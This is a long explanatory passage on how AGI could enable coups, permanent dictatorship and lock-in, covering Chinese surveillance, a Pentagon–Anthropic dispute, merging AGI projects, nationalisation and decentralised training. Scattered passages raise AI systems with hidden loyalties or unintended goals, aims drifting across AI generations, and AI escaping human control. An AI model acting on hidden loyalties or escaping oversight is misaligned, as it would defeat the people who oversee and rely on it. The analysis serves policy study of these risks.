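In another respect, though, the comparison with oil may be too mild, because oil governments still need soldiers and police and fear revolts. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi government promised about $130 billion in housing, jobs and other benefits. A government with automated police would have less reason to be generous, because it could put down a revolt without relying on people who might sympathise with it.

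### Facial recognition and protest in China

China provides some evidence of how AI can already help a government prevent protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched 9,267 reported incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. In the three months after an incident, local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition software and more high-resolution cameras.

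It is harder to tell whether the software reduced protest, because the places that bought it also had more unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes protests more or less common and which local governments don't control. They found that the same protest-friendly weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in places that hadn't. The result held in checks for differences such as local wealth.

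This is fairly good evidence that the technology helped, but it doesn't show how many protests the technology prevented. The counts of unrest come from news reports, so part of the effect could be that places with tighter control also had less coverage of protests. The purchases may also have come with more police. The study's largest clear figure is for the companies that sold the software, which produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before it, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation may therefore support each other, so dictatorships won't necessarily fall behind in AI.

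Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced an earlier digital surveillance system. Afterwards, the counties spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public services. Xu argues that once a government can identify its enemies, it needs to deal only with them and no longer has to keep everybody fairly content.

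Extensive surveillance hasn't made protest impossible. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's strict Covid rules despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. The police could identify many of the demonstrators afterwards, but they couldn't easily have arrested a large part of the population, because people still had to make and process arrests. An AGI could do much of the processing, and robots could perhaps make the arrests.

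### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, both of which would also be useful to a would-be autocrat. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it had to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for either use and that the surveillance laws predated what AI could do.

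On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with sabotage by hostile powers in mind. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation followed in early March.

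The Pentagon had a serious argument. Unlike Anthropic's executives, elected leaders answer to voters for how they use the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may decline the government's business, but that a company supplying a critical system creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. The government also said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government was still defending the designation in May while looking for ways to use the company's newest model.

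Anthropic had much less control than this suggests. The restrictions were only terms in a contract. The company couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and it had no technical means of changing or switching off a model after delivery.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, and that the government had kept negotiating with the company it called a threat. She permanently blocked the designation under the first law but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as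 MeriTalk reported.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the second law. In April it had refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. It weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth was responsible for judging the risks of new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

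Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the decision would expose companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

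The government wanted to decide for itself which lawful uses to make of a product it was paying for. The dispute doesn't prove that it planned to spy on Americans or use autonomous weapons against them. But it did test several checks on the government. Courts heard a company's complaint against the president, and one ruled in its favour. Congress also began to respond, and by July a defence bill contained a ban on designating American companies as supply-chain risks for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

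Federal officials offered much less resistance. Several agencies began cutting off Claude the day of the president's post, before the Pentagon had produced its written justification. Cancelling software is a trivial request compared with firing on a crowd, so this is weak evidence of how officials would behave in a coup. It is more relevant to gradual takeovers, which consist mostly of small requests.

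Anthropic's refusal also didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms it wanted. Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Competition between AI companies makes it harder for any one of them to control the government, but also harder for any one of them to refuse its demands. A joint refusal by all the leading companies would have carried more weight.

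### What a would-be ruler would still need

*AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that its dangers depend on AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and today's models still fall short. They can do much intellectual work, but a coup with machines also needs robots that can fight in a city and an army that has bought many of them. The paper cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might one day cost less than $1, but a robot that is cheap to run may not fight well. Armies usually take years to adopt new equipment, though a war could speed this up, and so could AI that designed the equipment much faster.

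Other institutions would have some of that time to adapt. American states run their own elections, and governors command the National Guard unless the president takes it over. The United States also has about 18,000 police agencies. A president who controlled every federal robot might still face state governments with their own AI and armed forces. In a smaller or more centralised country, most of what a usurper needs to control may be in one building.

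Adapting would be hardest in an emergency. The Washington court was reluctant to interfere with the Pentagon during the war with Iran, and judges might be even more cautious if they believed a foreign rival was weeks away from superintelligence. Judge Lin's final judgment came six months after the president's order, and most of an intelligence explosion could happen in that time.

The would-be ruler might also not trust the AI. Nobody can rehearse a coup, and the robots might have a hidden loyalty to the company that built them or goals that nobody intended. Suppose a president values absolute power at 3, a comfortable retirement at 1 and prison at 0. If a failed coup leads to prison, trying one is worthwhile only if it has more than a one in three chance of success. Suppose the robots have an 80% chance of obeying. If they obey, the rest of the army has a 70% chance of staying out of it,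 and if the army stays out, the public has a 50% chance of giving in. The coup then has a 28% chance of succeeding, so the president is better off retiring. But a president who expected to go to prison after leaving office would have nothing to lose by trying.

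## Would concentrated power have to be cruel or permanent?

Cruelty and permanence don't always go together, but the last step of the argument is that life would become dystopian and stay that way if a company, an army or a president used AGI to gain power that nobody could vote away or take back by force. A mild regime might last for centuries. The Khmer Rouge, an example 80,000 Hours uses, murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but Vietnam's army drove them out after less than four years.

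Even without atrocities, concentrated power might leave people comfortable but with no political say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to get it back. The paper notes that this could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous. The definition doesn't specify how widely people must share that influence, so it's unclear whether a world in which ten people decided everything would count as disempowerment.

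The future might also reflect only a few people's values. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. A kind Roman emperor with AGI might have fed everyone in the empire but kept slavery forever.

People disagree about how bad it would be to live comfortably with no say in how they are governed. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live may be less troubled by having no say. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours, and many of them have tolerable lives. But dictatorships today sometimes become democracies, and people under a permanent regime could not hope for that.

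### What sort of person would be in charge?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that a person who decides to seize power is probably less moral than average. People vary enormously in kindness, and taking over a country appeals most to ruthless, self-obsessed people.

Some made-up numbers show how much this might matter. Suppose 1% of people are dangerously callous, and a callous person is 20 times as likely as anyone else to seize power. Callous people would then make up

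0.01 × 20 ÷ (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) ≈ 17%

of those who seize it. That is a huge increase, but five out of six usurpers would still not be callous. The ratio would have to be about 100 for callous people to make up half.

How a ruler gains power probably affects how likely they are to be cruel. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* that revolutionary dictatorships are the worst, because revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers. Later dictators tend to be milder, since a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists. Mao Zedong's eventual successor, for example, was the pragmatic Deng Xiaoping. This is a generalisation from a small number of regimes. If it is right, an executive whose company pulled ahead of its rivals may be less dangerous than a general who stormed a parliament. It would also mean that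 a revolutionary who never died, or who left an exact copy of himself in charge, would prevent the usual improvement.

There is experimental evidence that power makes people behave worse. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues put people in charge of small groups and let them decide how much money everyone received. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. Leaders with more followers or more of these options did this more often. Those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The sums were small, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to someone who controls a country.

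History also suggests that unchecked rulers are dangerous. The political scientist Barbara Harff studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that those under autocracies were three and a half times as likely to lead to mass killing as those under democracies. But all of her cases were countries in upheaval, whose rulers had reason to be afraid, and a ruler with a loyal robot army might not have any.

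### Would security make a ruler kinder?

80,000 Hours considers the possibility that a ruler who was certain to stay in power would be less cruel, but doesn't find it very convincing. Autocrats censor and torture people partly to stay in power, so a secure ruler would have less reason to do either, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives.

Nobody can properly test whether complete security would make a ruler less cruel, because no ruler has ever had it. Stalin's example is discouraging, since his Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938, after he had already defeated his main rivals in the party. A ruler who looks safe to others may not feel safe. Fear of revolt also restrains rulers, even though it can provoke them, and a secure ruler would lose that restraint.

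Another hopeful argument is that AGI might create so much wealth that a ruler could be generous to everyone with a small share of it. Paying $50,000 a year to each of the world's eight billion people would cost $400 trillion, nearly four times what the world produces today. In an economy a hundred times as large, the same payments would take less than 4% of output.

The arithmetic is sound, but it isn't evidence of what the ruler would want. Over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them another $3 a day would cost about $0.9 trillion a year, or 0.8% of world output, and the rich countries haven't done it. It would be easier for a world ruler, who would control world output and wouldn't have to persuade other governments to contribute.

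A decent person who never wanted to rule might also take control, because several developers were racing to build unsafe AI and concentrated power seemed the lesser evil. This scenario is almost pure conjecture, and claimed reluctance is hard to use as a test of character because coup leaders regularly say they had no choice.

Some rulers give up great power. The Spanish dictator Francisco Franco supervised the education of Prince Juan Carlos, chose him as his successor, and boasted that he had left everything "tied up, and well tied up". After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped dismantle the dictatorship, and by the end of 1978 Spain had a democratic constitution.

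### How a regime could outlive its founder

Franco couldn't control what his successor wanted. Caplan thinks this problem is the main reason totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. In extracts from "The Totalitarian Threat" that he published on Econlib in 2005, he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began to move towards a market economy under Deng. Hitler's Reich lasted less than thirteen years, but military defeat ended it. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be brief or whether the world was lucky.

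Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian states. To last, they need successors who believe in the system. But if freer countries exist, the state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, so a state can survive this dilemma. In a later post on Econlib (2008), Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

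AGI might solve the problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the fullest case for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which William MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). They point out that an AGI is software, which people can copy exactly. A dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent could train an AGI that understood it and aimed to enforce it. The AGI would then either run the country or supervise the robots that did the policing and fighting. It would also stop anyone from building robots that didn't obey the constitution.

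The regime would keep copies of the AGI in many places. Suppose there are ten, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and the survivors replace any that are lost. If the losses are unrelated, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 0.01^10, or one in a hundred billion billion. But a war or a shared design flaw could still destroy them together.

The working AGIs would have to learn, and learning might change their goals. The regime could load the original AGI from storage to check whether they had changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

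The constitution could be good, or could let people change it. But a dictator could use the same method to preserve his own wishes. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect.

MacAskill also thinks a lasting dictatorship might not need to oppress anyone, because most of its citizens could be AIs designed to approve of it, and parents might be able to choose their children's preferences too. Such a society might not meet the usual definition of dystopia, since its members would want to live in it. But very few people's values would still shape the future, and people alive today, who weren't designed to approve of the dictatorship, would have to live through the transition.

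### Would the AI keep the ruler's aims?

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that something can last forever and still change. Cities, companies and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change a great deal. Software doesn't age, yet it "consistently rots" because a program that stays the same gradually stops working as everything around it changes.

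Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's partial answer is to reload a stored copy of the original AGI to correct its successors, which a company can't do with its founders. But the stored AGI would know nothing about the centuries since its creation. If it has to judge a dispute over a technology invented after it was trained, it must first learn about that technology, and then it is no longer exactly the original. It may also have to judge successors far more capable than itself.

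Patell and Guest see a similar difficulty in any commitment built into AI. Each system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. Developers can't yet steer one system's behaviour reliably, and doing so across many generations would presumably be harder. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its aims intact, the aims would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations (0.99^100). If the chance per generation were 99.99%, the chance of surviving all 100 would be about 99%. A ruler who made the AI's goals unchangeable would also be unable to correct mistakes in them.

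A regime could avoid much of this risk by not building new generations of AI, but only if it had no rivals. Otherwise it would face a new form of Caplan's dilemma, because it would have to keep upgrading its AI to keep up, and each upgrade might change the AI's aims. Such a change wouldn't necessarily free anyone, since the AI's new goals might be worse for people than the dictator's.

### Who could still bring it down?

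Sienicki and Sienicki hold that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. They distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are ever to regain it. East Germans had very little influence over their government in 1988, but the Berlin Wall fell the next year. To show that a regime is permanent, one has to explain why every way of regaining influence would stay blocked.

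Mass protest is one way to end concentrated power. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. One reason they give is that large peaceful movements persuade soldiers and officials to change sides. Persuasion wouldn't work on robots that always obeyed, and a strike would achieve little if nobody needed the strikers' work.

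AI could also find opponents before they organised. Besides the kind of surveillance China already uses, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions lie detection, which is still being tested. A new ruler might not have to build much of this. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that features useful to authoritarians, such as centralised personal data and weak oversight, occur in democracies too. The systems often didn't need to be advanced or even very accurate.

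Dictators have usually had more to fear from insiders than from popular uprisings. Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and insiders removed 205 of them in coups. Caplan notes that almost all dictators have in practice shared power with others, whom it was risky to ignore.

AGI would reduce the number of insiders a ruler needs, but those who remained would have more to gain from betrayal. If ten people controlled a superintelligence, any of them might try to shut out the other nine. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever takes control of the system also takes control of the whole state. The leadership of a country that won the AI race might therefore be unstable. But for everyone else, a snap coup might only replace one ruler with another.

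Foreign rivals could invade and overthrow a regime, as Vietnam did in Cambodia. Even if they never invaded, they could shelter refugees and show people that another way of life was possible. Hanson doubts that one power would take over the world, because he doesn't expect any AI project to leap far ahead of the rest. However, MacAskill points out that a regime could survive among rivals if new technology made defence much easier than attack. Governments might even use AGI to enforce treaties that protected each of them from the others.

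A regime could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such stages would last 1,270 years. If the regime has a 10% chance of falling in each stage, its chance of surviving all seven is 0.9^7, or about 48%, and that chance approaches zero as more stages are added. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves with every stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

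A regime can therefore last indefinitely only if its risk of collapse keeps falling, which would be much easier with no foreign rivals left. This is why Caplan thinks moving towards world government is the great political danger. He warns that people who want a world government to prevent other global catastrophes could help bring about totalitarianism, which he considers a greater threat.

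## Would it be safer to spread AGI among more hands?

A regime without rivals is harder to remove, which is a reason to want several holders of AGI. But the more holders there are, the more likely it is that at least one is malicious or careless. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of being someone who would badly misuse AGI, the chance of having at least one such holder would rise from 10% with one holder to about 65% with ten.

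| Number of holders | Chance that at least one would misuse it | Chance that all would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 88% | practically zero |

AGI would be safest in many hands if trustworthy holders could always stop the others, because misuse would then succeed only if every holder was bad. It would be safest in very few hands if one bad holder could do enormous harm before anyone reacted. Seizing a country is probably closer to the first case, because a usurper has to overcome everyone else. Releasing an engineered virus is closer to the second.

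The chances are linked, though, because one government can put pressure on three companies at once, and competition might make all three careless. So going from one holder to three protects people less than the table suggests.

### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how merging competing Western AGI projects into one would affect racing, information security and the concentration of power.

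A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so its managers could more easily stop to fix a safety problem. This benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Companies also compete to look responsible by examining each other's models and publishing safety research. Anthropic decided to delay its next training run even though OpenAI was level with it, which is a small sign that competitors can slow down.

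Merging Western AGI projects could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling compute might lengthen it, leaving more time to pause before superintelligence. But a merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might merge its own developers in response. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

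A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security, but it would also be a more tempting target. Suppose each of three projects has a 20% chance of having its model stolen. If the thefts are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. One project with a 30% risk would be clearly safer, unless its importance attracted enough extra attacks to raise the risk to 49%. Forethought expects a merger to protect models more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The US government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

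The effect on power is the clearest of the three. A merger would remove the competitors best able to notice a hidden loyalty or expose other wrongdoing. It would also remove the main commercial reason to sell good AI cheaply to everyone else and tie the project more closely to the government. To limit this power, the project's founders could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from lobbying and buying media companies. But without competitors to lose customers to, the project would sell good products only as long as its rules required it.

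Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but guesses that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. The answer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a tenth and raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by three percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10% should oppose the merger, because it would lower that risk by only one point. At 50%, the reduction would be five points, and they should support it. Forethought puts the risk from misalignment below 10%, so a reader who thinks it is higher could accept most of the reasoning and still favor a merger.

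They also think that how well AGI projects are run and overseen matters more than how many there are. A well-run monopoly with real outside oversight might be safer than five companies under incompetent regulation.

Some people favour designing a good single AGI project now because they expect projects to merge anyway. Rising training costs, the usual reason for expecting this, imply only that there will be fewer projects, not that there will be one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, a second developer can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less compute than outsiders had assumed makes a merger forced by cost look even less likely.

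### A project shared by democracies

The case for a single project is stronger if several governments share it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what would be desirable if an intelligence explosion made the first AGI project a de facto world government. A company would be a poor candidate, because corporate boards exist to protect shareholders and have no experience governing a population. A government-led project would start with more legitimacy, and if several governments shared it, the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

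The proposal would include only democracies. One reason is that the United States would probably refuse to share control with everybody. Another is that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

Forethought also argues that leaving out the remaining countries would reduce moral diversity only slightly. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people takes eight tenfold increases, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion takes only about one more. This count treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, and the billions of people outside the coalition might reasonably disagree that their exclusion matters so little.

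Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, roughly in line with its population. One vote per country would give each of about a hundred small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. One vote per person would let a country gain power by creating digital citizens. Fixed shares would become less fair as real populations changed, so the arrangement would be temporary and the members would renegotiate it after some years.

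The model for this is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a group of countries set up under interim rules in 1964. The American member began with 61% of the votes, and its share fell under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. This is an encouraging precedent for a country giving up formal control, although controlling telephone satellites was worth far less than controlling AGI would be.

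Votes would also have to be enforceable after the project succeeded. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so an American president who lost a vote might keep the data centres. The other members could spread the hardware among several countries, or threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them, although withholding them, like a blockade of Taiwan, would have little effect in the short run. Forethought presents the note as work in progress. It says that the possibility of world government makes these features more attractive, but doesn't claim that they are best overall.

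### The calls for nationalisation

In autumn 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He points out that an Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% but continues to develop it. Many readers thought he wanted the government to buy the companies out. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

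His argument is persuasive if a company is about to become stronger than the state, because voters can remove a government but not OpenAI's board. However, a government takeover looks legally difficult. The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it.

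Ackerman objects to an industry that is embedding itself in the security state. The larger problem with confiscation is that it would give the industry's models to that same state. The state had already punished Anthropic for refusing some uses of Claude, and after nationalisation no company would be left to refuse. A change of owner also wouldn't make a dangerous model safe unless the government then slowed its development.

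Other proposals call for only partial public ownership of the companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders for the public to own half of each large AI company, and early talks between Trump officials and developers about the government owning shares. According to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5% stake.

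The effect of a government stake in AI companies depends on its size. With 5%, a government would share the profits but have little control, though it might become reluctant to regulate companies it profited from. With half of every leading developer, it could control them all while they still looked like competitors. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes stakes of any size because officials would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He prefers taxes and rules that apply to every business. In *Who should own AI?*, a reply to two economists who wanted to nationalise parts of the industry, Khanna (2026) takes a similar view, that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player.

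### The case for giving AGI to everyone

Advocates of dispersal think even several companies are too few. Ben Goertzel, who founded SingularityNET in 2017, has long argued that AGI should develop like the internet or the Linux operating system, which no single company or country owns. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also expressed a fear of concentrated control in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He had run nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by some group. Delay won every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers don't represent the general public, but the result shows that some technology enthusiasts fear a monopoly more than a long delay.

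The best argument for spreading AGI is that many holders can check one another. Opposition parties and newspapers could use their own AGI to expose a president's legal tricks, and users could detect an assistant's bias by comparing it with another model. People who have a model's weights can also examine it much more thoroughly than people who can only send it questions. Access to the weights helped auditors find a hidden aim in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.

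Developers also cannot take back open weights once they have released them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government imposes sanctions. Customers of closed models don't have this security. Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and federal agencies lost access to Claude on the president's order.

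*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher on Windows on Theory, makes the political case for decentralising AI. It recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who disliked the giant computers of companies like IBM and helped create the personal computer. The essay accepts that AI carries real risks but warns that governments have often used real threats to take away freedoms. It also argues that a free society may be unable to reach decentralised AI by centralised means, because revolutions that concentrate power often end in authoritarian rule. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a related argument in an August 2026 manifesto. Mike Masnick of Techdirt agreed that centralisation is dangerous but considered Zuckerberg the last person to trust with the remedy.

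Windows on Theory concedes that computers became smaller and cheaper in the 1970s, while the most capable AI systems have kept getting bigger. Even if everyone had the same AGI, some could run far more copies than others. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Someone with one such chip and the same model could do only a tiny fraction of the work. A data centre of that size still had less than 2% of the world's AI compute, so everyone else together could outmatch its owner, but only if the few cloud companies that own much of the rest were willing to help.

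### What a blockchain can enforce

SingularityNET's remedy is to put AI on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers so that no single one can quietly change an entry. A blockchain can record who paid whom, who owns which tokens and how they voted. It can also run smart contracts, programs that transfer tokens automatically when certain conditions are met.

In SingularityNET's marketplace, developers advertise AI services and customers pay for them in tokens, which a smart contract holds until the developer claims them. The AI runs on ordinary servers that the developer owns or rents, so if the developer switches them off, the service ends and the blockchain can't restart it. The marketplace may help small developers find customers and help customers switch suppliers, but it does not put the models or chips under common control.

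A blockchain can also store a digital fingerprint of a model, which lets anyone check whether a file is the original. But this doesn't stop somebody from copying the file, retraining the copy and using it in secret. Cryptographers know how to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but for large models the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer.

Buterin proposed a more ambitious use in January 2025. Powerful AI chips would work only if they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, which could then pause AI everywhere in an emergency. Publishing the signatures on a blockchain could help ensure that a pause applied to every chip, not just one country's. But the chips themselves would enforce the pause, so the plan depends on manufacturers building in the signature check and nobody bypassing it.

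Token holders can vote on some matters that a blockchain does control, such as how to spend a shared fund, but they normally have one vote per token, not one per person. In 2022 the analysis company Chainalysis studied ten major organisations governed by token votes and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. That is more unequal than share ownership among American households.

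Low turnout makes control even cheaper. If the owners of only 20% of the tokens vote, someone with just over 10% of all tokens can win every vote. Buying that many would drive up the price, but an AI company or a government could probably afford it. Buterin himself has criticised this kind of voting because people can buy votes, or borrow tokens just long enough to vote.

The blockchain Steem shows how a takeover can happen. The entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it in February 2020, along with the company's large holding of tokens. The network's operators tried to freeze those tokens. In March, three cryptocurrency exchanges used tokens that their customers had deposited to help Sun vote the operators out. Many users then copied the software and its records, left out Sun's holding and started a new network called Hive.

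Defenders of decentralisation can fairly point out that the users escaped, which is harder for an ordinary company's customers. But Hive's founders only had to copy a ledger and some software. The losing side in a dispute over AGI could also copy an open-weight model, but not the data centre that ran it.

### How large are decentralised training runs?

If independent participants could train a frontier model together, they wouldn't need a company to give them one. This community training would spread power among more people, but a company training its own model at several locations would not. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, which could all belong to one owner. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates such projects from community training, which takes place over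 the internet with no central point of control.

The main technical obstacle is slow internet connections. Computers that train a model together normally have to exchange their results after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a large 2024 model this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest run of this kind up to March 2026. Each participant had a full copy of the model and worked as follows:

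1. The participant trained its copy for 30 steps on its own share of the data and calculated how much each of the model's numbers had changed.
2. From every block of 4,096 changes, it sent only the 64 largest, in a rough 2-bit form with a 12-bit label giving the position. It saved the rest to add to later rounds.
3. All participants downloaded the selected changes, averaged them and updated their copies.

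A full block takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, while a compressed one takes 64 × 14 = 896, which is 146 times smaller. Participants also communicated only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training.

Anyone with the right equipment could join without permission, but that equipment included at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. Because strangers could take part, the organisers needed a way to detect cheats. A program called a validator tested whether a participant's changes improved the model, and whether they helped more on the data that participant was supposed to have used than on other data. It then chose whose work to include in each round. The Bittensor blockchain coordinated the participants and their rewards. The project also relied on Cloudflare, an American company, for the storage through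 which participants shared their changes.

A single organization can sometimes halt a network that has many participants. In July 2024, the foundation behind Bittensor halted normal transactions on the network after thieves stole about $8 million in tokens. This probably protected users, but the foundation could use the same power to stop other people's transactions.

Pluralis Research found a way to include people with cheaper chips. Its paper *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 computers, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained a model called Pluralis-8B in 40 days. Each computer held only one section of the model, and no participant ever had all of it. This prevents any single member from taking the model, although a group with one copy of each section could put it together. Users also depend on the network staying online, so they lose the main advantage of open weights, which is that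 nobody can withdraw them.

A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token of training text. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so it took about 6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26, which gives a rough idea of what a frontier run can require.

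| Run | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | about 1/3,900 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 1/210 |
| 100 days on a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak | about 2 × 10^25 | about 1/5 |

Epoch AI doubts that decentralised networks will reach frontier scale this decade, though matching the largest project of this kind so far would bring a decentralised training run surprisingly close to the frontier in compute. That project is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research. Epoch AI also found that decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year, so a 210-fold gap would take almost four years to close. But growing 20-fold a year is much easier from a tiny start than it is to sustain.

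Splitting the work across separate groups of computers would make it less efficient. Going from one group to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If the pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

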